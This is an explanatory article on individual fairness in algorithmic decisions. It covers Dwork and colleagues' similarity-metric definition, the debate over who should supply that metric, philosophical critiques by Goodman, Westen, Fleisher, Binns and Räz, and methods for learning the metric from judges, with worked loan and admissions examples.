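# Who defines similarity in individual fairness

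## What individual fairness requires and who was meant to supply the metric

Individual fairness is a standard for judging decisions about people, particularly those an algorithm makes or advises on, such as whom a bank lends to, whom a university admits, or whom a court releases before trial. It requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision receive similar treatment. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel gave the idea its mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), a preprint that became a conference paper in 2012. They compared how differently an algorithm treats two people with how different those people are for the task at hand. Anyone with access to the algorithm can compute the difference in treatment, but someone has to judge how different the people are and supply that judgment as a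 similarity metric. Researchers have not agreed on where this metric should come from.

### The definition

Take a decision with two outcomes, approving or refusing a loan. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, the algorithm M does not pick an outcome outright. It assigns each person x a lottery over the outcomes, M(x), and then draws from that lottery, so that an applicant might have an 80 per cent chance of approval. The similarity metric d gives the distance between any two people for this one task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (as different as two people can be). The outcome distance D gives the distance between two lotteries. For a yes-or-no decision the simplest choice of D is the gap between the two people's chances of approval. The algorithm is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

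D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The difference in how two people are treated can be no larger than the difference between them. "Metric" is a slightly loose term here, because Dwork and colleagues require only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves.

The definition includes a lottery because a fixed cutoff separates people who are nearly identical. An applicant one point above the line gets the loan and an applicant one point below does not. Under such a rule the gap in treatment between two people is always either 0 or 1, so the definition would require the same answer for any two people at a distance below 1. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook that Hardt later co-wrote, concludes that only randomised decisions can satisfy the criterion, but concedes that deciding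 by lot offends many people's moral intuitions, above all in criminal justice. Lotteries are easier to defend in hiring and lending, where someone who loses one draw can apply elsewhere.

### Three loan applicants

Suppose a bank approves Ana with probability 0.9, Ben with probability 0.8 and Carla with probability 0.3. Ben's and Carla's chances differ by 0.5, so the policy is unfair if the metric places them 0.1 apart but fair if it places them 0.6 apart. The table shows the other pairs.

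| Pair | Gap in chance of approval | d under a strict metric | d under a lenient metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The bank treats Carla unfairly relative to both other applicants under the strict metric, but treats no one unfairly under the lenient one. The bank and the applicants are the same in both columns.

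The definition has no content until someone specifies d. If d is 0 for every pair, the bank must give everyone the same lottery, although it can choose any lottery it likes. If d is 1 for every pair, the inequality forbids nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bank could then approve Ana with probability 1 and Carla with probability 0, for any reason or none. *Relative notions of fairness* makes much the same point, finding "little normative substance beyond consistency" in the principle.

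Even a fully specified d leaves the bank a good deal of freedom. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker, whom they call the vendor, specify its loss from each outcome. They then look for the lotteries that minimise the expected loss while obeying the inequality, which a computer can do efficiently with a linear program. Suppose approving Ana earns the bank 10, approving Ben earns 6 and approving Carla loses 8. Under the strict metric, the bank does best by approving Ana always, Ben with probability 0.9 and Carla with probability 0.8. If Carla's loan would lose 20 instead, the best probabilities are 0.2 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben and 0 for Carla. Both policies are fair by the same metric, though one lends to nearly everybody and the other to almost nobody, because individual fairness limits how far people's approval probabilities can differ but not how high or low they are overall.

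The outcome distance, D, also has to be chosen. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version based on ratios, which takes the ratio between two people's chances of each outcome and uses the logarithm of the largest. By that measure Ana and Ben are not close, because Ben is twice as likely as Ana to be refused, which puts them 0.69 apart. Ben and Carla are 1.25 apart. The gap between Ben and Carla is therefore less than twice the gap between Ana and Ben on this measure, but five times as large on the other. Whoever supplies d has to know how D works, because d limits how differently two people may be treated, and a sense that they are "quite similar" is not enough to set that limit.

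### How it differs from group fairness

Most fairness tests in use compare groups instead of individuals. The best known, statistical parity, requires that each group receive an outcome at the same rate, for instance that a bank approve the same share of women as of men. Testing it takes only a count of outcomes in each group, with no metric. Dwork and colleagues argued that it permits treatment that is plainly unfair to individuals. For example, an employer can interview the right proportion of minority candidates but deliberately pick unqualified ones, in order to claim later that interviewing minority candidates is a waste of time. Individual fairness prevents this if d places a strong minority candidate close to a strong majority candidate, because the two must then have nearly equal chances of an interview. But Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees parity only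 when the two groups are close under d, meaning that you could turn one group's distribution into the other's by moving people a short distance on average. Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict is disputed. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly, not from a clash of principle.

### Where the metric was to come from

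Dwork and colleagues treated the metric d as an input and acknowledged that justifying its availability was one of the most challenging parts of their work. Ideally, they wrote, the metric expresses ground truth, but where that is unavailable, it may reflect the best approximation that society has agreed on. They cited the philosopher John Rawls for the requirement that the metric be public, and they wanted it open to discussion and continual refinement. They expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

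Ground truth for similarity is most plausible in medicine. Dwork and colleagues pointed to AALIM, a cardiology decision-support project that matched patients to similar past patients using heart sounds, ultrasound videos and physicians' reports, though it did not yet yield the distances they needed. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use the example of chest X-rays, where d should measure how alike two images are in their evidence for pneumonia. Doctors might disagree about that, but the answer depends on something in the lungs. For loans or bail, the natural candidate is each person's true probability of repaying or reoffending, but nobody observes that probability, only a single outcome, such as whether the person repays a particular loan. Dwork made this point in a later lecture, according to George's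 summary, *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*. According to the same summary, the metric would have to come from a system that is already fair, and such a system does not always exist.

The proposal therefore depends mostly on society's agreed approximation, but in 2011 Dwork and colleagues described no procedure for reaching agreement, nor what should happen if a regulator and a civil rights organisation put forward different metrics. They thought existing machine-learning techniques could partly automate the distances between members of the same group, while comparisons across groups might need human insight. In their example, a minority culture steers its most talented students toward engineering, while the majority culture steers them toward finance. A distance computed from university subjects would put the best students of the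 two cultures far apart, but someone who knows both cultures would put them close together. They suggested that one way to use that knowledge is to build a metric on the majority first and then match each minority member to a counterpart in the majority.

Dwork and colleagues also allowed for a metric that deliberately departs from how people currently are. Some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, and d can be based on the adjusted scores. *Relative notions of fairness* gives a numerical example in which people might agree at the outset that a score of 1200 earned in some circumstances corresponds to 1400 earned in better ones. The mathematics works equally well with an adjusted metric because it is, as Dwork and colleagues write, "agnostic as to the 'correctness' of the metric". This flexibility is useful to a regulator, but it also means that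 no theorem in the framework can show that the regulator has chosen a bad metric.

Dwork and colleagues also suggested, in one paragraph, that users of online services might supply the metric themselves. Users could say which of their own attributes should count, perhaps by choosing from a menu of metrics. The rest of the framework assumes a single metric for everyone, and they left open whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people.

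### Keeping the metric away from the vendor

The proposal was firm that the vendor should not write the metric. Dwork and colleagues described their attitude to vendors as "fundamental skepticism" and built the framework around it. Their running example was an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, which a credit card company then used to decide which card to show each visitor first. Under their framework, the network is a trusted party that holds the data and assigns people to segments by a lottery that satisfies the inequality. The card company may express any commercial preference through its loss function, but it cannot loosen the constraint. It also cannot undo the protection afterwards, because two people with similar chances of landing in each segment also have similar chances of seeing each card, whatever rule the company uses to turn segments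 into cards.

The separation is incomplete because d measures similarity *for a task*, and the vendor usually defines the task. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who aims to hire people who will accept a low salary. For that task, applicants are similar if they are equally willing to work for little, and treating them alike would satisfy the criterion. Applicants may instead consider two people similar if they need the job equally or would benefit from it equally. An outside body that wants to exclude the employer's metric has to judge which goals an employer may legitimately pursue. Philosophers have raised the related objection that individual fairness is circular, because deciding who is similar may already require a view of what is fair. Fleisher discusses this objection in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*

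Dwork and colleagues defended the idea of a metric as practical by pointing out that institutions already use them. Lenders have credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test scores. The difference between two people's scores is a distance. Dwork and colleagues asked institutions to make these metrics public, but they cautioned in a footnote that a credit score is a single number, most naturally read as a measure of quality rather than similarity.

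A quality score differs from a similarity metric in more than one way. A score ranks people, while a distance is the same in both directions and only limits how far their treatment may differ. Dwork and colleagues note that one advertiser may want customers with poor credit and another customers with good credit, and that a single metric of creditworthiness can govern both. A single score also erases differences of kind. A recent graduate with no history of borrowing and a homeowner who once missed several payments may have the same score, which puts them at distance zero. Perhaps a lender should treat them alike, but relying on the score settles the question without anyone arguing for the answer. Sometimes it is right to treat very different people as similar. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork described two college applicants who are very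 different but about equally desirable as members of the student body. She said a good metric has to compare such apples and oranges and return something meaningful.

### Asking people for distances

If no existing score will do, one can ask people. Dwork and colleagues posed this as an open mathematical question. Suppose there is a right metric, d*, and a panel of experts who can state d*(x, y) for any pair put to them. Experts are expensive, and even 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs, so the panel can't judge them all. Dwork and colleagues asked how few pairs the panel could judge and still allow someone to compute a metric d that is within a fixed factor of d*, in either direction, for every pair. They suggested that known methods for compressing a table of distances might help, as long as one tolerates large errors on a small fraction of pairs. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum later developed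 algorithms that answer versions of the question, as did Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, and others.

Much of that later work begins by changing the question put to the panel. Few people have practice in saying that two loan applicants are 0.35 apart, and fewer could keep such numbers consistent over hundreds of pairs. In a triplet query, judges instead say whether person A is more similar to B or to C, which Ilvento expects them to find much easier. But these comparisons reveal only the order of the distances, so the scale must be set some other way. If a judge answers without error, multiplying every distance by five leaves all the answers unchanged. In the loan example, that would turn the strict metric's distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the bank's policy, which was unfair, would become fair.

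Researchers also cut down the number of questions by assuming that d has a particular shape. The usual assumption is a Mahalanobis distance, which computes d from people's recorded features with a weight on each feature and on each pair of features. In the notation of Olson and colleagues, with x and y as lists of features and K as the table of weights,

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)).

Suppose K covers two features, income and debt, in standardised units, with a weight of 1 on each and −0.9 in the entry that links them. If one person has one unit more of both income and debt than another, they are only 0.45 apart, because the extra debt offsets the extra income. If one has one unit more income and the other has one unit more debt, they are 1.95 apart. Ordinary straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases. With ten features, K contains 55 separate numbers, far fewer than half a million pairs,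 but this reduction helps only if the judges' sense of similarity has this form and depends on recorded features.

In a cruder approach, the judge says only whether two people are similar, and a tolerance, ε, sets the largest gap in scores that the algorithm may leave between similar people. If the judge calls Ben and Carla similar, the bank's policy fails with ε at 0.1 and passes with ε at 0.5, so whoever chooses ε also helps decide whether the policy counts as fair.

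All of this assumes that the panel's members agree. Real judges differ, and the standard measure of their agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two judges each call 80 per cent of pairs similar and give the same answer on 74 per cent of pairs. Two people answering at random in those proportions would match on 68 per cent. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, here 6 points out of 32, or about 0.19 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level.

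In 2016 Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she did not think humans could agree on who should be treated similarly to whom, and that she had no idea how to get a good answer from machine learning or statistics. The same people also need different metrics for different purposes. For example, advertisers of hair products may reasonably distinguish between customers whom advertisers of financial products may not. Her remedy, which she called "sunshine", was to publish the metric, expect it to be wrong at first, and give people the right to argue about it and influence how it changes. This is a retreat from the 2011 wording, in which society had already agreed on an approximation. Publishing the metric lets people contest it but leaves open whose objection should prevail.

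### Who supplies it in practice

Three of the five original authors returned to the problem with two new colleagues in *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). They wrote that assuming a given metric "may be unrealistic in certain settings" and that their earlier framework had to some extent reduced the problem of fairness to finding a fair distance function. Thirteen years later, Olson and colleagues still name the missing metric as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide adoption.

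Researchers who need a metric d to run an experiment generally choose one themselves. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) acknowledges that the choice requires deep knowledge of the domain, then adopts straight-line distance between people's features "for simplicity". Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, are more explicit about the consequences of the choice. They link each person to everyone within a set distance in a standardised feature space and compare that person's prediction with a weighted average for the neighbourhood. If the cutoff is too small, many people have no neighbours, and their unfairness score is zero by construction. If it is too large, the method compares people who are not meaningfully alike. Their diagnostics report how many people a given cutoff leaves isolated, but not whether the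 neighbours are the right people to compare. In both papers the modeller has in effect made that judgement, which is close to the arrangement Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent.

Regulators have found group tests easier to prescribe. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules requiring each audit to include selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity (DCWP, 2023). The State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But calculating selection rates is straightforward, and an auditor can do it without deciding whether any two applicants are alike.

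## Philosophical arguments about whether similarity can be defined before fairness

Philosophers and lawyers argued about whether similarity can be defined before fairness long before computer scientists did. If a person could tell which applicants are alike just by examining them, similarity could be defined first and fairness would follow from it. But if judging who is alike already requires a view about what is fair, whoever supplies the metric d is setting the standard of fairness as well as measuring people.

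### Treating like cases alike

The rule "treat like cases alike" goes back to Aristotle, who emphasized that unlike cases should be treated differently. According to the philosophy website The Great Ideas (2022), he thought some people are so fundamentally unequal to others that they ought to receive unequal treatment. Modern writers who think all people are equal in the way that matters most use the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion. Both sides can follow the rule perfectly while disagreeing about which people are alike.

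The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, explained why the rule cannot settle such a disagreement. If two things are similar whenever they share a property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, then no two things are similar. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if having a property just means belonging to some class of things, every pair shares the same number of classes. In a world of three objects, each pair shares exactly two, the class of those two and the class of all three. If those objects were Ana, Ben and Carla, the loan applicants in the earlier example, they would come out equally alike whatever their incomes. In a world of n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻²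 classes, which is 256 when n is ten.

Goodman argued that even if we count only the important properties, similarity still varies, because importance depends on context and purpose. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice a suitcase's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about where it is going. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquids, one water and the other hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The colourless liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together. Naming the relevant respect removes the ambiguity but makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying that two applicants are similar in having repaid an earlier loan means only that both repaid one.

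Some philosophers reply that certain resemblances don't depend on anyone's purposes. Blue, for example, is closer to purple than to yellow. Goodman doubted this even for simple qualities, and asked whether middle C is more like the D beside it or the C an octave above. Loan applicants are harder to compare than colours or notes because they differ in dozens of ways, and someone has to weigh those differences against each other.

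Goodman also saw problems with measuring similarity by asking people. Psychologists map colours and sounds from paired comparisons, but he thought their results create a standard of similarity more than they reflect one, because nobody can say which everyday conditions the laboratory ought to reproduce. Answers about pairs can also mislead. If one disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red, every pair shares a colour but no colour appears on all three. Likewise, a judge who calls each pair among three applicants similar may have a different reason each time, and a metric fitted to those answers would place all three close together even though no single reason applies to them all.

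In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that "people who are alike" has to mean people who are alike by some moral standard, because no two people are alike in every respect and all people are alike in some. He thought this standard already tells us how to treat each of them. If a law grants a pension to everyone over 65, a 70-year-old whom the pension office turns away can cite the law. Pointing out that other 70-year-olds received their pensions adds nothing. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* describes this as a logical claim that statements of equality reduce to simpler statements of rights. Westen wanted lawyers to give up the rhetoric of equality altogether.

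Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, answered that Westen had proved only that equality is insufficient by itself, which is obvious, and not that it is meaningless. He held that we need the concept of equality to recognize that different treatment matters at all. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, still maintained that equality is empty because of what the word means.

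Individual fairness is a good test of this dispute because a metric is unlike a pension rule. A bank that knows Ana and Ben are 0.1 apart still does not know what it owes either of them, and Ben can complain only by comparing his treatment with Ana's. No simpler statement of his own rights could replace that comparison, so Westen's reduction fails here and Chemerinsky is right that the comparison adds something. Westen's other claim still holds, because the figure of 0.1 has to come from outside the principle.

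### Choosing the features already takes a moral judgment

In 2021 the philosopher Will Fleisher applied this tradition to algorithms. He gave four arguments that individual fairness cannot define fairness and should not be anyone's only test of it. In the argument closest to Westen's, the metric d must count the features that it is fair to count, and no others, but we can't identify those features from the idea of similarity alone. Someone therefore has to judge what is fair before d exists, so defining fairness in terms of d is circular.

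Fleisher compares two universities. The first trains an admissions model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success well because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second trains its model on a policy that adds points to black applicants' test scores to offset possible bias in the test and unequal access to coaching. Under this policy, a black applicant with 1250 counts as close to a white applicant with 1400. Race affects d at both universities, and both models can satisfy the inequality. Fleisher thinks the second model is clearly better, even for someone who doubts that affirmative action is permissible. Since the first model is accurate, only a judgment about fairness can explain why the second is better.

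Fleisher also doubts that the cardiology project mentioned by Dwork and colleagues could supply a suitable metric, because a measure of how alike two patients are medically is unlikely to contain any view about fairness. This doubt seems right if the task is rationing treatment, but it is less convincing for diagnosis. Diagnosis still involves a moral judgment that medical evidence is what should count, but hardly anyone disputes that judgment.

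Binns starts from much the same premise but draws a more constructive conclusion. He uses luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off than others through circumstances they did not choose. A policymaker who holds this view can build it into d. If two applicants have the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language, the policymaker can define d so that this applicant counts as better qualified. A group measure can express the same view. Binns therefore argues that the two kinds of fairness do not rest on different principles, and that what matters is why the policymaker believes groups differ.

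| Assumed cause of the difference between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Distance based on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Distance based on adjusted scores | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that predictions are equally reliable for each group. For example, among applicants with a predicted 70 per cent chance of repaying, 70 per cent of both the men and the women repay. In one of Binns's examples, a bank finds that men have repaid more often, then learns that its clerks were more lenient with men's deadlines. The bank could adjust women's repayment records before computing distances between applicants, or require equal approval rates. Either way, a man may be refused a loan and complain that a woman with a worse raw record got one. His complaint is really about how the bank explains the records,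 not about whether it chose an individual or a group measure.

Binns shows that individual and group measures can reflect the same moral view, but they can still give different results for the same policy. Suppose a college adds 100 points to the scores of a disadvantaged group, which gives the two groups the same average. If one group's scores are more spread out, a selective college will still admit a larger share of that group, so it can satisfy individual fairness under the adjusted metric and fail statistical parity.

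### Satisfying the inequality while harming people

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough to define fairness. A definition of fairness should exclude every unfair policy, but some unfair policies treat similar people similarly. One example is an admissions system that rejects every applicant. In another, the designers of an individually fair system for predicting reoffending raise every defendant's risk score by the same amount, for no reason. The differences between defendants' scores stay the same, but every defendant has grounds for complaint.

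A defender of individual fairness could say that these policies are unjust or harmful without being *unfair*. Fleisher answers that fairness plausibly requires a decision-maker to be able to justify its treatment of each person, and that nobody would correct a rejected applicant for using the word "unfair". If the defender is right, he adds, individual fairness becomes less relevant to making algorithms ethical, because it permits conduct that is plainly wrong. In practice, self-interest would stop a college from rejecting everybody, since it would soon have no students, but it does not rule out the inflated risk scores, because the harm falls on defendants.

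Both of these policies make everyone worse off. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proved that a decision-maker can also satisfy the inequality while harming one group more than another. If a model that gives each person a score is individually fair, its scores can be changed by any rule that never widens the gap between two of them, and the new model will be individually fair too.

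One such rule picks an interval, gives everyone inside it the score at its lower end, and moves all higher scores down by the width of the interval. The table shows the effect of this rule on two invented groups of job applicants, using the interval from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Score before | Score after | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 40% | 10% |
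| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 40% | 0% |

Both groups begin with an average score of 0.42. Afterwards group A averages 0.36 and group B 0.39, so the change has broken statistical parity, which Räz defines here as equal average scores. For an interval from t to t′, where f_A and f_B describe how common each score r is in the two groups, group A's average falls further than group B's by

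∫ (r − t) [f_A(r) − f_B(r)] dr, taken from t to t′.

In the example this is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.03. Räz also proved that a second rule, which he calls folding, preserves individual fairness. Folding reverses the order of scores within the interval, so some stronger candidates end up below weaker ones, and it makes the gap between the groups twice as large.

The proof requires the model to return a single number for each person instead of a lottery, and D to be the plain difference between two numbers. Group A must be at least as common as group B throughout the interval and strictly more common in part of it. The same share of each group must score above the interval, although Räz notes that a big enough imbalance inside it can make up for a difference above it. If the two groups have identical distributions of scores, this method cannot single one out. But the proof does not depend on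 d, so a regulator with a perfect similarity metric would be just as exposed as one with a poor metric, and would need a separate check on group averages to notice the change. Merging scores into risk bands can have the same effect, even if the decision-maker intends no harm.

Räz's other argument does concern d, and the features it compares. If an employer's records distinguish every applicant from every other, as photographs or DNA sequences would, and d is 0 for identical records and 1 for all others, then every pair of applicants is at distance 1 and every model is individually fair. Räz describes this as a form of individualised justice and offers it as a counterexample to Binns, who had argued that individual fairness never treats people purely as individuals. Binns's reason was that everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result, which makes individual fairness a fine-grained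 kind of group treatment. The two positions are closer than they seem, because individual fairness in Räz's example can treat everyone as unique only by placing no limit on how the employer treats them.

Basing d on the truth about people does not automatically help. Räz considers a rule that counts two applicants as alike only if they have exactly the same probability of success. The more an employer knows about each applicant, the fewer exact matches there are, and the rule again forbids very little. A graded metric avoids this by placing applicants with chances of 0.80 and 0.81 only 0.01 apart. The problem comes from all-or-nothing distances and from how much weight d gives to features that set one person apart from everyone else.

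### Shared bias among the judges

If building d takes moral judgment, asking people seems a natural way to supply it. Fleisher calls this approach promising but objects that a metric learned from people's answers will also contain the errors they share. He argues that averaging over many judges cancels only errors that vary at random from judge to judge, that people also make systematic errors, including ones about race and gender, and that an algorithm learning from their answers cannot distinguish these errors from sound judgment. A learned metric may therefore encode the bias it was meant to correct.

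Averaging many judges' estimates of similarity reduces their random errors but not a bias they share. Suppose that judges' estimates of the distance between two applicants scatter around the right value with a typical error of 0.2. The average of 100 judges will typically be off by only 0.02. But if every judge also places applicants with foreign-sounding names 0.2 too far from everyone else, the average of 10,000 judges will still put them 0.2 too far away. A bank using the resulting metric could then give those applicants a chance of approval up to 0.2 lower than a correct metric would allow.

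Fleisher acknowledges that researchers dispute how much implicit bias matters, but he points out that biases people know about and hide would corrupt the metric just as badly. The argument establishes a risk whose size will vary with the task and the panel, and perhaps with the method of choosing judges. Fleisher's remedy is to use a group measure alongside the learned metric, since a disparity that no judge notices in any single pair can still show up in the totals.

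### Values with no common scale

Fleisher argues from incommensurability that an accurate metric d might not exist, even if the judges are unbiased. Such a metric has to combine every value that bears on the task into one number. Some moral values have no common measure, so tasks that involve them have no accurate d.

The evidence for the second premise is a small-improvement test. Adele has to choose between a job at a charity and a job as an assistant professor, and after careful thought she prefers neither. If the jobs were exactly equal in value to her, the slightest bonus would decide the matter. But when a friend offers her 20 dollars to become a professor, she is still undecided, and reasonably so. The jobs were therefore not equal, though neither was better. Real numbers cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. To explain such cases, Ruth Chang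 argues for a fourth relation between options, which she calls parity, while John Broome argues that "better than" is vague. Fleisher needs only the claim that real numbers cannot represent these comparisons, which follows on either account.

He then runs the test on a college admissions committee. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the entrance test. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee cannot choose between them. Claire retakes the test and scores 1320, and the committee still cannot choose. Let Alice be the ideal applicant, so that distance from Alice measures how far someone falls short. Fleisher derives three statements:

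- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1300)
- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire with 1320)
- d(Alice, Claire with 1320) < d(Alice, Claire with 1300)

The first two imply that Claire is the same distance from Alice before and after the retake, but the third implies that the distances differ, so no metric can satisfy all three.

The contradiction is real, but it depends on Alice, the ideal applicant. By measuring everyone against her, Fleisher turns d into a ranking of applicants by quality, which individual fairness does not require. He writes that she only makes the argument easier to state, but without her, the committee need not say that the better score brings Claire closer to an ideal. The committee could place Bridget 0.05 from Claire both before and after the retake, and place Claire's two applications 0.01 apart. These distances are consistent, and since a distance does not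 rank people, the committee can still treat Bridget and Claire as tied.

The remaining part of the objection is about why the distance should be 0.05 and not 0.3. If charity work and science prizes have no common scale, no fact about Bridget and Claire determines the number, so someone has to stipulate it. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, but he concedes that this would constrain decisions much less. Group measures avoid this problem, but they require assigning people to groups, which is contentious for a category such as race.

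### When people want different outcomes

The outcome distance D also involves a choice about what matters. This is easy to miss in loan examples, because every applicant wants the loan. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a university that arranges job interviews for three equally qualified students. The first would most like to meet employer X, the second Y and the third Z. Since d is 0 for every pair, individual fairness requires that all three face the same lottery over employers. The university could give each student a one-third chance of each interview, but it could not give each student their first choice. The usual D counts an interview with X and an interview with Y as completely different outcomes, even when both students are happy with what they get.

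Economists have an older standard, envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers anyone else's outcome to their own. It permits the ideal assignment, but it can demand too much. A fourth student with far lower grades who also wants to meet X would envy the first, and the university could satisfy the standard only by treating the two alike. Kim and colleagues therefore relax individual fairness only as far as people's own preferences allow. For every pair x and y, there must be some alternative lottery p for x such that

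D(p, M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), and x likes M(x) at least as much as p.

When the first student is compared with the second, p can be an interview with Y. Giving her that interview would have satisfied the original inequality, and she prefers the interview with X, so she has no complaint. The fourth student may envy her, but if d places them far apart, the university has not treated him unfairly. Kim and colleagues proved that the highest total welfare possible under their rule can exceed the highest possible under individual fairness by a factor that grows with the number of people or outcomes.

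The rule gives the people affected a say over which differences in treatment count against the decision-maker, though not over who is similar to whom. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows what those people want. Kim and colleagues warn that estimates of preferences may be less accurate for a minority, and that the available outcomes may suit the majority. In one of their examples, a parent who is qualified for a technology job would rather see online advertisements for toys. Individual fairness requires the platform to show this parent the job advertisement as often as it does a qualified non-parent. Their rule lets the platform show the toy advertisements instead. That helps the parent if the preference is real, but a platform that infers the preference from parenthood alone could hide job advertisements from mothers.

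### Individual fairness as a standard instead of a definition

Defenders of individual fairness can accept that the definition is circular but deny that this matters. On this view, people record moral judgments they have already made in the metric d, then use the inequality to check whether an algorithm follows them. Fleisher considers this reply and finds it promising for tasks that have a coherent metric. A council that sets a speed limit also relies on a prior view of what is dangerous, and nobody objects that the limit is circular, because drivers can know it and the police can enforce it.

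One of Fleisher's own examples shows how the inequality can do this. A college agrees that family wealth should not affect admission. Two applicants from the same school have similar grades and test scores and differ mainly in wealth, so d places them 0.01 apart. A model trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a score of 0.9 and the poorer one 0.7. Nobody at the college decided to favour wealth, and neither score would look suspicious alone, but comparing them reveals a gap of 0.2, which is 20 times the gap the college's standard allows. The college therefore learns something from the check, even though the moral judgment came first.

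Räz accepts that people should make their fairness choices explicit, but asks why they should have to do so by specifying distances. They could instead require a model to preserve the order of applicants, or to equalise some rate between groups. His proof strengthens this challenge by showing that a model can respect every distance and still lower one group's scores more than another's. The reply therefore supports using d as one published standard among several, but doesn't settle who has the authority to write it. Binns observes that even a decision-maker who makes the right assumptions about discrimination may have no legitimate claim to make them.

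Whether the public can see the moral judgment depends on how people arrive at the metric d. Anyone can read and dispute a rule that counts a score of 1250 as equal to 1400 for certain applicants. A metric learned from judges' answers is harder to dispute. If it gives a large weight to gaps in employment, readers cannot tell from the published weight whether the judges thought that gaps predict poor work or were penalising women who had taken time off to raise children.

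## Theorems about learning the metric from one consistent judge

After a regulator has settled whose judgment should define similarity, someone has to turn that judgment into distances. Computer scientists usually study this step by imagining a single judge who has a fixed view of how similar any two people are for a task and answers questions accordingly. They have proved that one can approximate the judge's metric d, or obey it without writing it down, and that neither requires asking for the distance between every pair. Each theorem assumes something about how people judge similarity, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt some of these assumptions.

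### Measuring everyone from one person

A metric that understates distances is safe to use. If the judge puts two applicants 0.5 apart and the bank's metric puts them 0.3 apart, any policy that keeps their chances of a loan within 0.3 of each other also keeps them within 0.5. Ilvento therefore looks for a submetric, an approximation that never overstates d by more than a small error, α. Her method measures everyone's distance from one person, the representative r, and sets

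d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

The judge first answers triplet queries about r, such as whether r is more similar to x or to y. These answers are enough to sort everyone by distance from r. To place a new person, the judge compares them with the person in the middle of the sorted list, then with the person in the middle of the half where they belong, and so on until only one position is left. For 1,000 people this takes at most about 9,000 queries.

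The judge then states some distances as numbers, starting with those of the people nearest to and farthest from r. If those two distances differ by more than α, the procedure splits the list in half, and the judge states the distances at the ends of each half. Once the distances at the two ends of a stretch are within α of each other, the procedure gives everyone in it the distance of the member nearest to r. With α at 0.1 and 1,000 people, the judge has to give fewer than 100 numbers, although there are 499,500 pairs. For N people and a fixed α, the method takes on the order of N log N triplet queries and on the order of 1/α or log N numerical answers, whichever is larger.

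Suppose r is a loan applicant called Rosa, and the judge places Dev at a distance of 0.2 from her, Elif at 0.5 and Finn at 0.55. The table shows the submetric and the range in which the judge's own distance must lie.

| Pair | Distance under the submetric | Range for the judge's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dev and Elif | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Elif and Finn | 0.05 | 0.05 to 1 |
| Dev and Finn | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.75 |

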